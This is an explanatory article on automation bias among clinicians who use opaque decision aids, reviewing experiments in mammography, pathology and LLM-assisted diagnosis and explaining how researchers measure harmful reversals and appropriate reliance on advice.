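# Training clinicians to resist automation bias when they use opaque decision aids

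## What is automation bias, and what makes a decision aid opaque?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without properly weighing it against other evidence. In medicine, the suggestion often comes from a decision aid, which is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate, alert or treatment suggestion for a particular patient. Many of these aids are opaque, which means the clinician can see the inputs and the output but cannot examine how the software produced one from the other.

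Automation bias is older than opaque software, and much simpler equipment can cause it. *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (The World, 2016) describes the case of Brooke Levitt, a nurse ten months into her job at a San Francisco hospital, who had 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra to give to a 16-year-old boy. She correctly suspected that the dose was too large. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scan confirmed a dose of 39, and she gave it. A barcode scanner compares a drug with the order on file, so it can't detect a mistake in the order. Levitt dropped her doubt after a check that gave her no new evidence about whether the dose was safe.

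### Commission and omission

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied how people behave when a computer helps them monitor a flight. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it.

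One of her experiments provoked both errors. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. A few times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. A few other times, a gauge moved into its red zone and the aid gave no prompt. Students who followed the instructions would have relied on the gauges every time, but both errors were common.

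Skitka's account of commission errors covers two different lapses. Some people follow the computer without looking at the gauge, while others look at the gauge, see that it conflicts with the computer, and follow the computer anyway. Training people to check would help the first group but do little for the second, who already check.

Medical researchers adopted the term "automation bias" and its division into errors of commission and omission. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition on which users accept computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a shortcut that saves the work of looking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applies the two kinds of error to software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A doctor who drops a suitable drug because of a false alert commits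 an error of commission, and one who signs a harmful order because no alert appeared commits an error of omission. The second also counts as following a suggestion, because a doctor who has come to expect warnings can easily read the lack of one as clearance. Many tools also give clearance explicitly, and Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, report that the bias seems strongest when a machine classes a case as normal.

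### Complacency, anchoring and loss of skill

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, usually because other tasks compete for attention. Complacency differs from trust, since a nurse with too many patients may doubt a monitor and still have no time to look at it. If the monitor rarely fails, looking elsewhere may even be sensible. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, and proposed a single model of both. The two overlap because poor monitoring can lead to an omission error. But a radiologist who studies a scan carefully, finds nothing wrong and then accepts a false cancer mark from the software has monitored well and still shown automation bias.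 Medical writers do not always distinguish the two terms. Challen and colleagues, for example, at one point define complacency as giving a system's predictions more weight than they deserve, which is close to what most others call automation bias.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information came first. That information need not come from a machine; it could be a confident diagnosis in a referral letter. If a clinician reads the software's output before examining the patient, anchoring and automation bias both favour that output, and an observer can hardly tell them apart. If the clinician settles on a diagnosis first, anchoring favours that diagnosis, so a switch to the tool's wrong answer is better evidence that the advice caused the change. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) includes this diagnosis-first order in his description of good practice,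 which he calls calibrated reliance. Clinicians think of possible diagnoses before turning to the software, weigh its answer alongside the other evidence, and look into any disagreement. He presents this as one end of a continuum and does not claim to have observed clinicians who work this way.

Sánchez also lists loss of unassisted skill, which becomes apparent when the tool is switched off, as a harm distinct from automation bias. A doctor who has stopped reading heart tracings unaided may, after some years, read them badly. That doctor will then seldom form a correct opinion for wrong advice to overturn, and needs practice with tracings because a lesson on bias would not restore the skill.

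### Why distrust is no cure

Teaching clinicians to be suspicious of all advice may stop them from following wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. Sorting cases by whether the clinician or the aid was right makes this problem clear. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* sorts decisions about a disease of the esophagus in roughly this way. The same method works for any decision aid that gives an answer the clinician can compare with a first judgment.

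| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first right | They agree, and the clinician should keep the answer. | The clinician should keep the answer. Changing it is over-reliance, and the result is a harmful reversal. |
| Clinician first wrong | The clinician should adopt the tool's answer. Refusing it is under-reliance. | Following the tool does not help. If both make the same mistake, their agreement gives false reassurance. |

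Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clinician who ignores every suggestion is never misled by wrong advice, but also never uses correct advice to fix their own mistakes.

Suppose a doctor and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients. They disagree on 20 of them, and the tool is right about 12 of those 20. In that group, the doctor would make 12 mistakes by never following the tool and 8 by always following it. To make fewer than 8, the doctor has to distinguish the patients the tool is right about from those it is wrong about, so training has to improve that skill. Teaching general suspicion of the tool would move a doctor who always follows it from 8 mistakes towards 12.

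A single harmful reversal proves little about the clinician who made it. Advice has undue influence when it affects a decision more than its reliability warrants. A tool that is right in 12 of 20 disagreements with a doctor warrants a good deal of influence, and a careful doctor who gives it that much will still sometimes make an error by following it.

emDocs' *Medical Malpractice Insights*, a series for emergency doctors, has a case of the opposite failing. An emergency doctor judged a patient's electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to be normal despite the machine's printed interpretation. "I always disregard the computer reading," the doctor explained, citing greater experience. The claim, which also involved an internist and a cardiologist, ended in a $6 million settlement before trial. A settlement does not establish who was at fault. The doctor's rule is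 a poor one even so, because it gave the same answer whatever the machine printed and whoever the patient was. The commentary on the case grants that these readings have limited accuracy, and advises doctors who disagree with one to write down why.

### Three sources of opacity

Knowing the reasons behind a decision aid's advice would help clinicians sort good advice from bad. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on the scholar Jenna Burrell to identify three obstacles to knowing those reasons: deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model. A single product can present all three.

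Secrecy is the most obvious cause of opacity. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes a fictional case involving a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 58-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. The software rates her risk as low, so the staff delay a senior review, and some hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the model gave heavy weight to a fast heartbeat. When the staff later ask why her confusion counted for so little, the vendor cites its proprietary rights and declines to reveal the weights. The failures in the case are based on known problems with real sepsis models.

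Some risk scores are simple formulas that multiply each measurement by a fixed weight and add up the results. Hildt counts such models among those that are explainable by design. But even if the vendor publishes everything, a doctor who has never learned to read such a formula will get nothing from it. Teaching can remove this obstacle. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, think that regulation and education can ease both secrecy and ignorance, but that complexity is inherent in machine learning.

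Image classifiers illustrate how complexity makes a decision aid opaque. A deep neural network passes a scan through many layers of arithmetic, using a very large number of values learned from training examples, and in general none of those values corresponds to a sign that a radiologist would recognise. The developers can read every value and still be unable to say why a particular scan received its label. Hildt describes a project in which researchers used three such networks to sort brain scans into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia, and then applied LIME, a technique for explaining a model after the fact. LIME fits a second, simpler model that imitates the network's behaviour around one case, then identifies the parts of the image that mattered most to the simpler model. The brain areas it picked out overlapped only partly from one network to the next. The networks may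 have relied on different areas, or the simpler models may have imitated them poorly, and a doctor looking at the highlighted scans cannot tell which. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that such approximations can be unstable or unfaithful to the model, and that clinicians who take them for its actual workings may feel safer than they should. Zhang and Zhang raise the further difficulty that even a faithful explanation would describe statistical correlations, which might not translate into a medical reason.

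A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is opaque even though a doctor can ask it for its reasons. It generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far, and it generates an explanation the same way. The explanation may be medically sound and may even match what drove the answer, but nothing in the process guarantees that match. For example, a leading phrase in the doctor's question could tip the answer towards one diagnosis without appearing in the stated reasons. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text does affect the answer, but it can still omit other influences.

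Citations also reveal little about how an LLM arrived at its answer, because it can invent a reference or attach a real one to a claim that it would have produced anyway. A real reference still lets the doctor check whether the claim is true. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, argues that users will easily overlook fabricated statements because people tend to defer to automated aids. Its example of a likely commission error is a doctor who starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

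### What the clinician can still judge

Doctors rely every day on laboratory analysers whose workings few of them could describe. Sánchez points out that an analyser supplies a measurement for the doctor to interpret, while a diagnostic model supplies the interpretation itself. By the time the doctor receives that interpretation, much of the reasoning has already happened, and the doctor cannot follow it.

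In the sepsis case, a doctor who knew that the score relied on heart rate, and who saw a beta-blocker on the drug chart, would have had a specific reason to disregard a low result. If the tool is opaque, the doctor can't check the basis for its output against the facts of the case in this way. The doctor can still compare the output with the patient's symptoms, examination and test results, and ask how often the tool has been right before. Ibrahim and Hudson want a meaningful explanation to include the findings that drove the output, the logic in medical terms, and the known error rates for patients with a similar presentation. Calculating error rates doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, only a comparison of its past outputs with what happened to the patients.

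A clinician can give an unexplained alert as much weight as its track record justifies. Ibrahim and Hudson therefore go too far when they write that clinicians who cannot cross-examine an output must choose between blind compliance and complete rejection, although both extremes do occur. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, for example, seem largely to have disregarded software that alerted them to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. Hildt thinks the missing explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alarms, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers responded as they did.

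A decision aid's record of accuracy is a useful guide only if it comes from conditions similar to those in which the aid is now used. Challen and colleagues mention a system for reading eye scans that worked well with images from one make of scanner but failed with another until its developers added a step to correct for the difference. They also cite a model for predicting kidney injury that produced more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common. Some models report how confident they are in each prediction, which may alert a clinician to an unfamiliar case. Others produce a risk estimate even when important data are missing, and display it in the same way as any other estimate.

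## How often does wrong advice mislead clinicians, and whom does it mislead most?

Researchers measure how often wrong advice misleads clinicians by giving them cases with known answers and making the decision aid wrong on some of them. The results vary widely, partly because clinicians differ and partly because research teams made different comparisons. Accuracy under wrong advice was about 60 percentage points lower among junior radiologists in one experiment and about 4 points lower among qualified radiographers in another.

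### The experiments before 2025

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Inaccurate advice nevertheless lowered diagnostic accuracy regardless of its label. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to follow advice, and physicians who rate AI advice poorly can still be misled by it.

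Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would resist a faulty tool if they could see what its answers were based on. They recruited physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Each clinician read nine vignettes about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

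According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss, even though they exposed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw that the model was relying on bone density had good reason to disregard its assessment of the lungs, but few seem to have done so.

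The largest effects come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists scored each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

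Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. When the system suggested too high a category, the inexperienced group also moved further towards it than either of the other groups. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced radiologists. It also quotes Dratsch as surprised that the system's errors affected even highly experienced readers.

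These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice because they are measured from accuracy with right advice, which is higher than accuracy without advice. Suppose a radiologist would score 60% of a set of images correctly alone, 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. Accuracy with wrong suggestions is 60 points lower than with correct ones, but only 40 points lower than with none. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how the same clinician would have judged the same case without help, which several later studies recorded.

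### Cases the clinician had got right alone

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx twice, once alone and once with a model, at least two weeks apart. Each slide showed normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that may turn into cancer) or invasive carcinoma. The model gave a grade, a confidence score and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The order of the two rounds was random for each pathologist.

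In the assisted round, pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of carcinoma slides. The model had also missed it in 19 of those 35. In only five of the 19 had the same pathologist recognised the carcinoma when reading alone, so Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues go further than their data allow when they describe all 19 as errors that the model induced. In the other 14, the pathologist missed the cancer both times, so the model failed to help but may have made no difference. Even some of the five may reflect chance, since pathologists sometimes read a difficult slide differently the second time without any advice.

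All 19 errors fell on six slides, which had features such as crushed tissue or a normal surface lying over the tumour. The eight pathologists made 48 readings of these slides with wrong advice and still found the carcinoma in 29. The software had marked its confidence as low on all six, but the less experienced pathologists largely ignored this and accepted grades as mild as normal tissue. Two head and neck specialists also missed carcinomas, but they called them high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. One of them had rejected the software's suggestion of low-grade dysplasia in favour of that grade.

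In the same data, pathologists failed to follow correct advice more often than they abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. On another 15 readings, the model correctly identified carcinoma, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist still diagnosed high-grade dysplasia. Overall, the pathologists detected 82.7% of carcinomas without the model and 88.8% with it, or about 54 missed readings compared with 35.

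Wrong advice had a much larger effect in a British study of breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, assessed them again with commercial software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six.

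An eye tracker recorded how the readers searched. On cancers that the software had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 before. This small difference doesn't prove that a shorter search caused the readers to miss cancers, but it is consistent with an omission error.

False alarms had no such effect. On 14 cases without cancer that the software wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three marks, the highest of which scored 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area for recall when reading alone, but two did so with the software. The low score may have reassured them. The researchers advise manufacturers to focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss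 false alarms.

Six breast radiologists in Milan were worse at rejecting wrong suggestions. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave them 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision, they followed the wrong one in 65 of 180 cases. When they read the image first, they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases. Those 180 probably include cases in which the first reading was already wrong, so the radiologists probably gave up more than a third of their correct readings when the AI's wrong advice contradicted them.

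Reading the image first therefore made little difference in Milan. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes contrary research, in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. They deferred especially strongly when they first saw an explanation from a large language model.

Explanations had the opposite effect in Milan, where heatmaps cut both error rates to about 17%. The result may differ from Jabbour's because the Milan researchers altered the recommendations of a working model. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a heatmap could contradict the altered category and reveal the error. But a biased model's explanation fits its wrong answer, so the clinician has to notice that the reason is bad. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test with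 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and explanations added less than a percentage point, which could have been chance.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Three further studies directly compared more and less experienced staff. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) on 15 written breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT had drafted and two radiologists had checked. Each case had two versions, one with a correct estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

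Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. They looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis. The AI was a real model that had done well on its original test images but poorly on images from a hospital, and it was wrong on nine of the study's 21 examinations. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without software that raised some false alarms.

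| Study | Comparison | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct management with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77.3%, then 45.3% | 90.7%, then 89.3% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Correct diagnosis before wrong advice, then after it | 59.0%, then 49.4% | 68.6%, then 64.3% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Scans rated unremarkable alone, then with a false alarm | 19 of 30, then 7 of 30 | 19 of 30, then 19 of 30 |

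The less experienced group lost more accuracy in all three studies, as it did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Inexperienced readers lost about 40 points more than very experienced ones in the aneurysm study, 31 more among the residents, 23 more in Dratsch's experiment and only 5 more among the radiographers. The two radiographer groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but students reported changing their minds significantly more often, after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses compared with 19.3% for qualified staff.

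Some of this gap is a difference in skill. Even when the AI's estimate was right, the junior residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the correct BI-RADS group, so in many cases they probably had no correct judgment to give up. A beginner who doesn't know the answer and follows the tool's wrong advice makes an error, but may have weighed the advice sensibly. Susceptibility in the strict sense means giving up a correct judgment, and the study of residents could not measure it because nobody answered without advice.

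Lack of skill does not fully explain these errors. Residents still chose the management that fitted the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of the wrong-advice cases they had classified correctly. They also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, rating them at a median of two on a scale of one to five, against four for the right ones. Like some of the students in Skitka's flight simulator, residents could see a conflict and still follow the computer.

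Experience in the particular task seems to matter more than years in medicine. The senior residents were only a few years ahead of the juniors, but all the seniors had worked in breast imaging. The French specialists who made milder errors specialised in the head and neck. These comparisons involve very few people (ten residents on each side and five radiologists in Dratsch's most experienced group), so they show average differences between groups but little about any one clinician.

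Experienced clinicians seem to resist false alarms better than false reassurance. A false alarm directs the reader to a place on the image, where an expert can often recognise a harmless variant, as the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study did. When software fails to mark a cancer, the reader has no marked place to inspect, and skill in judging lesions doesn't help if the reader hasn't seen the lesion. The British screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more of the unmarked cancers with the software than without it.

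The senior residents, an apparent exception, managed 96% of the malignant cases correctly even when the AI called the risk too low. They were reading written reports that already spelled out the abnormal findings, so they had to judge the findings but not search for them. Knowing about AI is not a reliable defence, since NEJM Clinician reports that physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

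Junior clinicians may also have the most to gain from a good tool. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most, and concludes that the people who gain most are also most at risk. It adds that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can benefit too.

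Experience may even make clinicians less likely to accept correct advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians whether children described in real records needed referral for an autism evaluation. When the software was wrong, trainees were correct in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, trainees were correct in 11 of 16 decisions and fully trained clinicians in nine of 16. These numbers are far too small to settle anything, but they are consistent with trained clinicians discounting the software whether or not it was right.

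### Physicians who saw evidence against the tool

In most of these experiments the clinicians never learned whether the tool had been right. In practice they sometimes do, and they might adjust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who reported working as physicians. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In both experiments, recovery did not depend on the AI's classification.

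In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful treatment from many people because of a false label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but they gave it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

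The drug in the second experiment did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the others, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 17 or 18 of them recover, so physicians had plenty of evidence that the drug was useless. The ratings for the highly sensitive group are close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered and ignored those who recovered without it.

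The physicians averaged more than ten years' experience, yet they behaved much like the members of the public the same researchers had tested earlier. In the first experiment, neither a physician's general opinion of AI nor a belief that this system was reliable predicted how much treatment the physician gave, so these attitudes did not help identify the most susceptible physicians.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the classification. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the classification was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians' final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen. This argument is convincing for the useless drug but weaker for the label, because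 physicians who trusted the label left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated in the first experiment, and so learned little about how that group did without the drug.

The experiments also do not show that the effect is specific to AI. The earlier participants had followed a false classification without any mention of AI, and no physicians received the same labels from a human source. As in the study by Gaube and colleagues, authoritative advice in general may produce the effect.

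### Why these figures are not rates in practice

The experiments estimate what happens when a tool is wrong, but the harm in a clinic also depends on how often it is wrong. Researchers set that rate high on purpose, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few errors. Dratsch's system was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. In the British study, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Cancers made up two-thirds of the cases in that study, whereas breast screening normally finds cancer in about five or six women per thousand.

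The radiography study shows how much the error rate matters. Students' accuracy rose 13.0 points when the model was right and fell 9.6 points when it was wrong. Even though the model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, their overall accuracy rose 4.4 points. If the same gains and losses applied to a model that was wrong once in 20 cases, overall accuracy would rise about 12 points.

The gains and losses might change, though. People grow wary when they keep seeing errors, and the radiographers' average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale during a short session. Users of a tool that is nearly always right have little reason for caution, so they may follow its rare errors more readily than the participants in these experiments did. Experiments with high error rates can therefore overestimate the total harm but underestimate how often clinicians follow any single error.

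Invented errors also differ from real ones. The wrong risk estimates shown to the residents were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones, which a knowledgeable reader could notice. Real models tend to fail on difficult cases, such as the six laryngeal slides, where clinicians are also less sure. The settings were also unlike ordinary clinical work, since many of the radiography participants used mobile phones and no patient's treatment depended on the answer in any of these experiments. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

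The best evidence from practice is more favourable. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support helped find more cancers without increasing false alarms.

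MASAI also tracked cancers found between screening rounds. These should have become more common if radiologists had relaxed whenever the software found nothing and had missed many cancers as a result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which shows no sign of an increase, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial compared the overall results of two ways of reading and did not count harmful reversals, so wrong outputs may still have misled radiologists in individual cases. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

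Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that radiologists commonly under-rely on software in routine screening. The software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women in Stockholm. According to DOTmed, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom the software alone had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom a radiologist alone had flagged, even though the software identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial had raised concerns that radiologists agreed too readily with some false alarms and too rarely with correct alerts.

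## How is undue influence on clinicians measured?

Researchers detect undue influence by comparing a clinician's final decision with the tool's suggestion, the right answer and the judgment the clinician would have made alone. The unaided judgment is the hardest of these to establish. Some teams ask for it before showing the advice, while others estimate it from a separate group of clinicians who don't see the advice.

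### Asking first, or comparing groups

In one procedure, a clinician reads a case and records an answer, then sees the tool's suggestion and records a final answer. Researchers compare both answers and the suggestion with the correct answer. Psychologists had long used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) built on it to score reliance on AI.

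Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which either the person's first answer or the tool's suggestion was right, but not both. If a doctor and a tool both say "pneumonia" and the doctor's final answer is pneumonia, nobody can tell whether the tool had any effect. The counted cases include mistakes that right advice could correct, but resistance to wrong advice can be measured only in cases in which the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong.

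Readers who compare studies have to check the definitions, because the same behavior can have different names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, compares several naming schemes. Changing a wrong answer to the tool's right one is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

Researchers who compare groups don't ask clinicians for an answer before showing them advice. They randomly assign one group to see correct advice on a case and another to see wrong advice or none. If the groups' accuracy differs by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the advice. This design also resembles clinical work, where clinicians often see advice before they have settled on an answer. But it measures only average effects, so researchers can't identify a particular clinician who had the right answer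 and abandoned it.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use group data to estimate how often people switch answers, comparing the change that occurred with the maximum possible change. Suppose 60% of clinicians without advice answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and 45% of those who see a wrong suggestion do. The suggestion could have changed 60 answers in every 100 and seems to have changed 15, so clinicians accepted it about a quarter of the time. This is a net figure, so the result would be the same if 20 clinicians had moved to the wrong answer and 5 had moved away from it.

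Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the tool's advice has drawbacks too. They may defend what they have just written, or may have thought harder than usual because the form required an answer. Some would also change their minds on a second look without any advice, which researchers can allow for by asking another group to reconsider without it. Researchers can also collect the unaided reading weeks earlier, as the French pathology study did, but day-to-day variation in doctors' judgments then gets mixed with the tool's effect.

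Researchers can also combine the two designs by recording every clinician's first answer and then randomising whether the advice is right, wrong or absent. The first answers show which correct judgments clinicians gave up, and the randomisation shows how many of those changes the advice caused.

### What an average can hide

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question unaided, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that draws on and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them when CORA was wrong. CORA made its errors itself, so they were not seeded (inserted on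 purpose by researchers).

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Readers can reconstruct what happened to all 736 decisions from the published counts.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 473 decisions: 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 48 decisions: 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Physician first wrong | 171 decisions: 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 decisions: all stayed wrong |

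The physicians corrected 110 mistakes and made 23 new ones. The average reports only the difference, a gain of 87 right answers. Three simple rates keep the gains and losses apart:

- Harmful reversal rate = right answers changed to wrong ones ÷ all right first answers = 23 ÷ 521 = 4.4%.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = mistakes corrected by adopting the tool's right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool right = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%.
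- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept ÷ cases where the clinician was first right and the tool wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%.

The harmful reversal rate depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. CORA was wrong in one decision in eight, so most correct first answers were never at risk from its advice. Where CORA contradicted a correct answer, physicians abandoned that answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. Harmful reversals in this study could therefore seem rare or common, depending on the denominator.

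In six of the 23 reversals, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so wrong advice can't explain the change. A confusing passage, a second thought or a misclick might. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so they cannot tell how many of the other 17 reversals, or of the 110 corrections, would have happened anyway.

RAIR and RSR depend less directly on the tool's error rate, but each is misleading alone. A doctor who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR and an RAIR of zero. Clinicians' RSR scores are also based on different cases, because a case counts only if the clinician first got it right. A weak clinician's score is based mostly on easy cases and lucky guesses, while a strong clinician's includes hard cases on which wrong advice may be more tempting.

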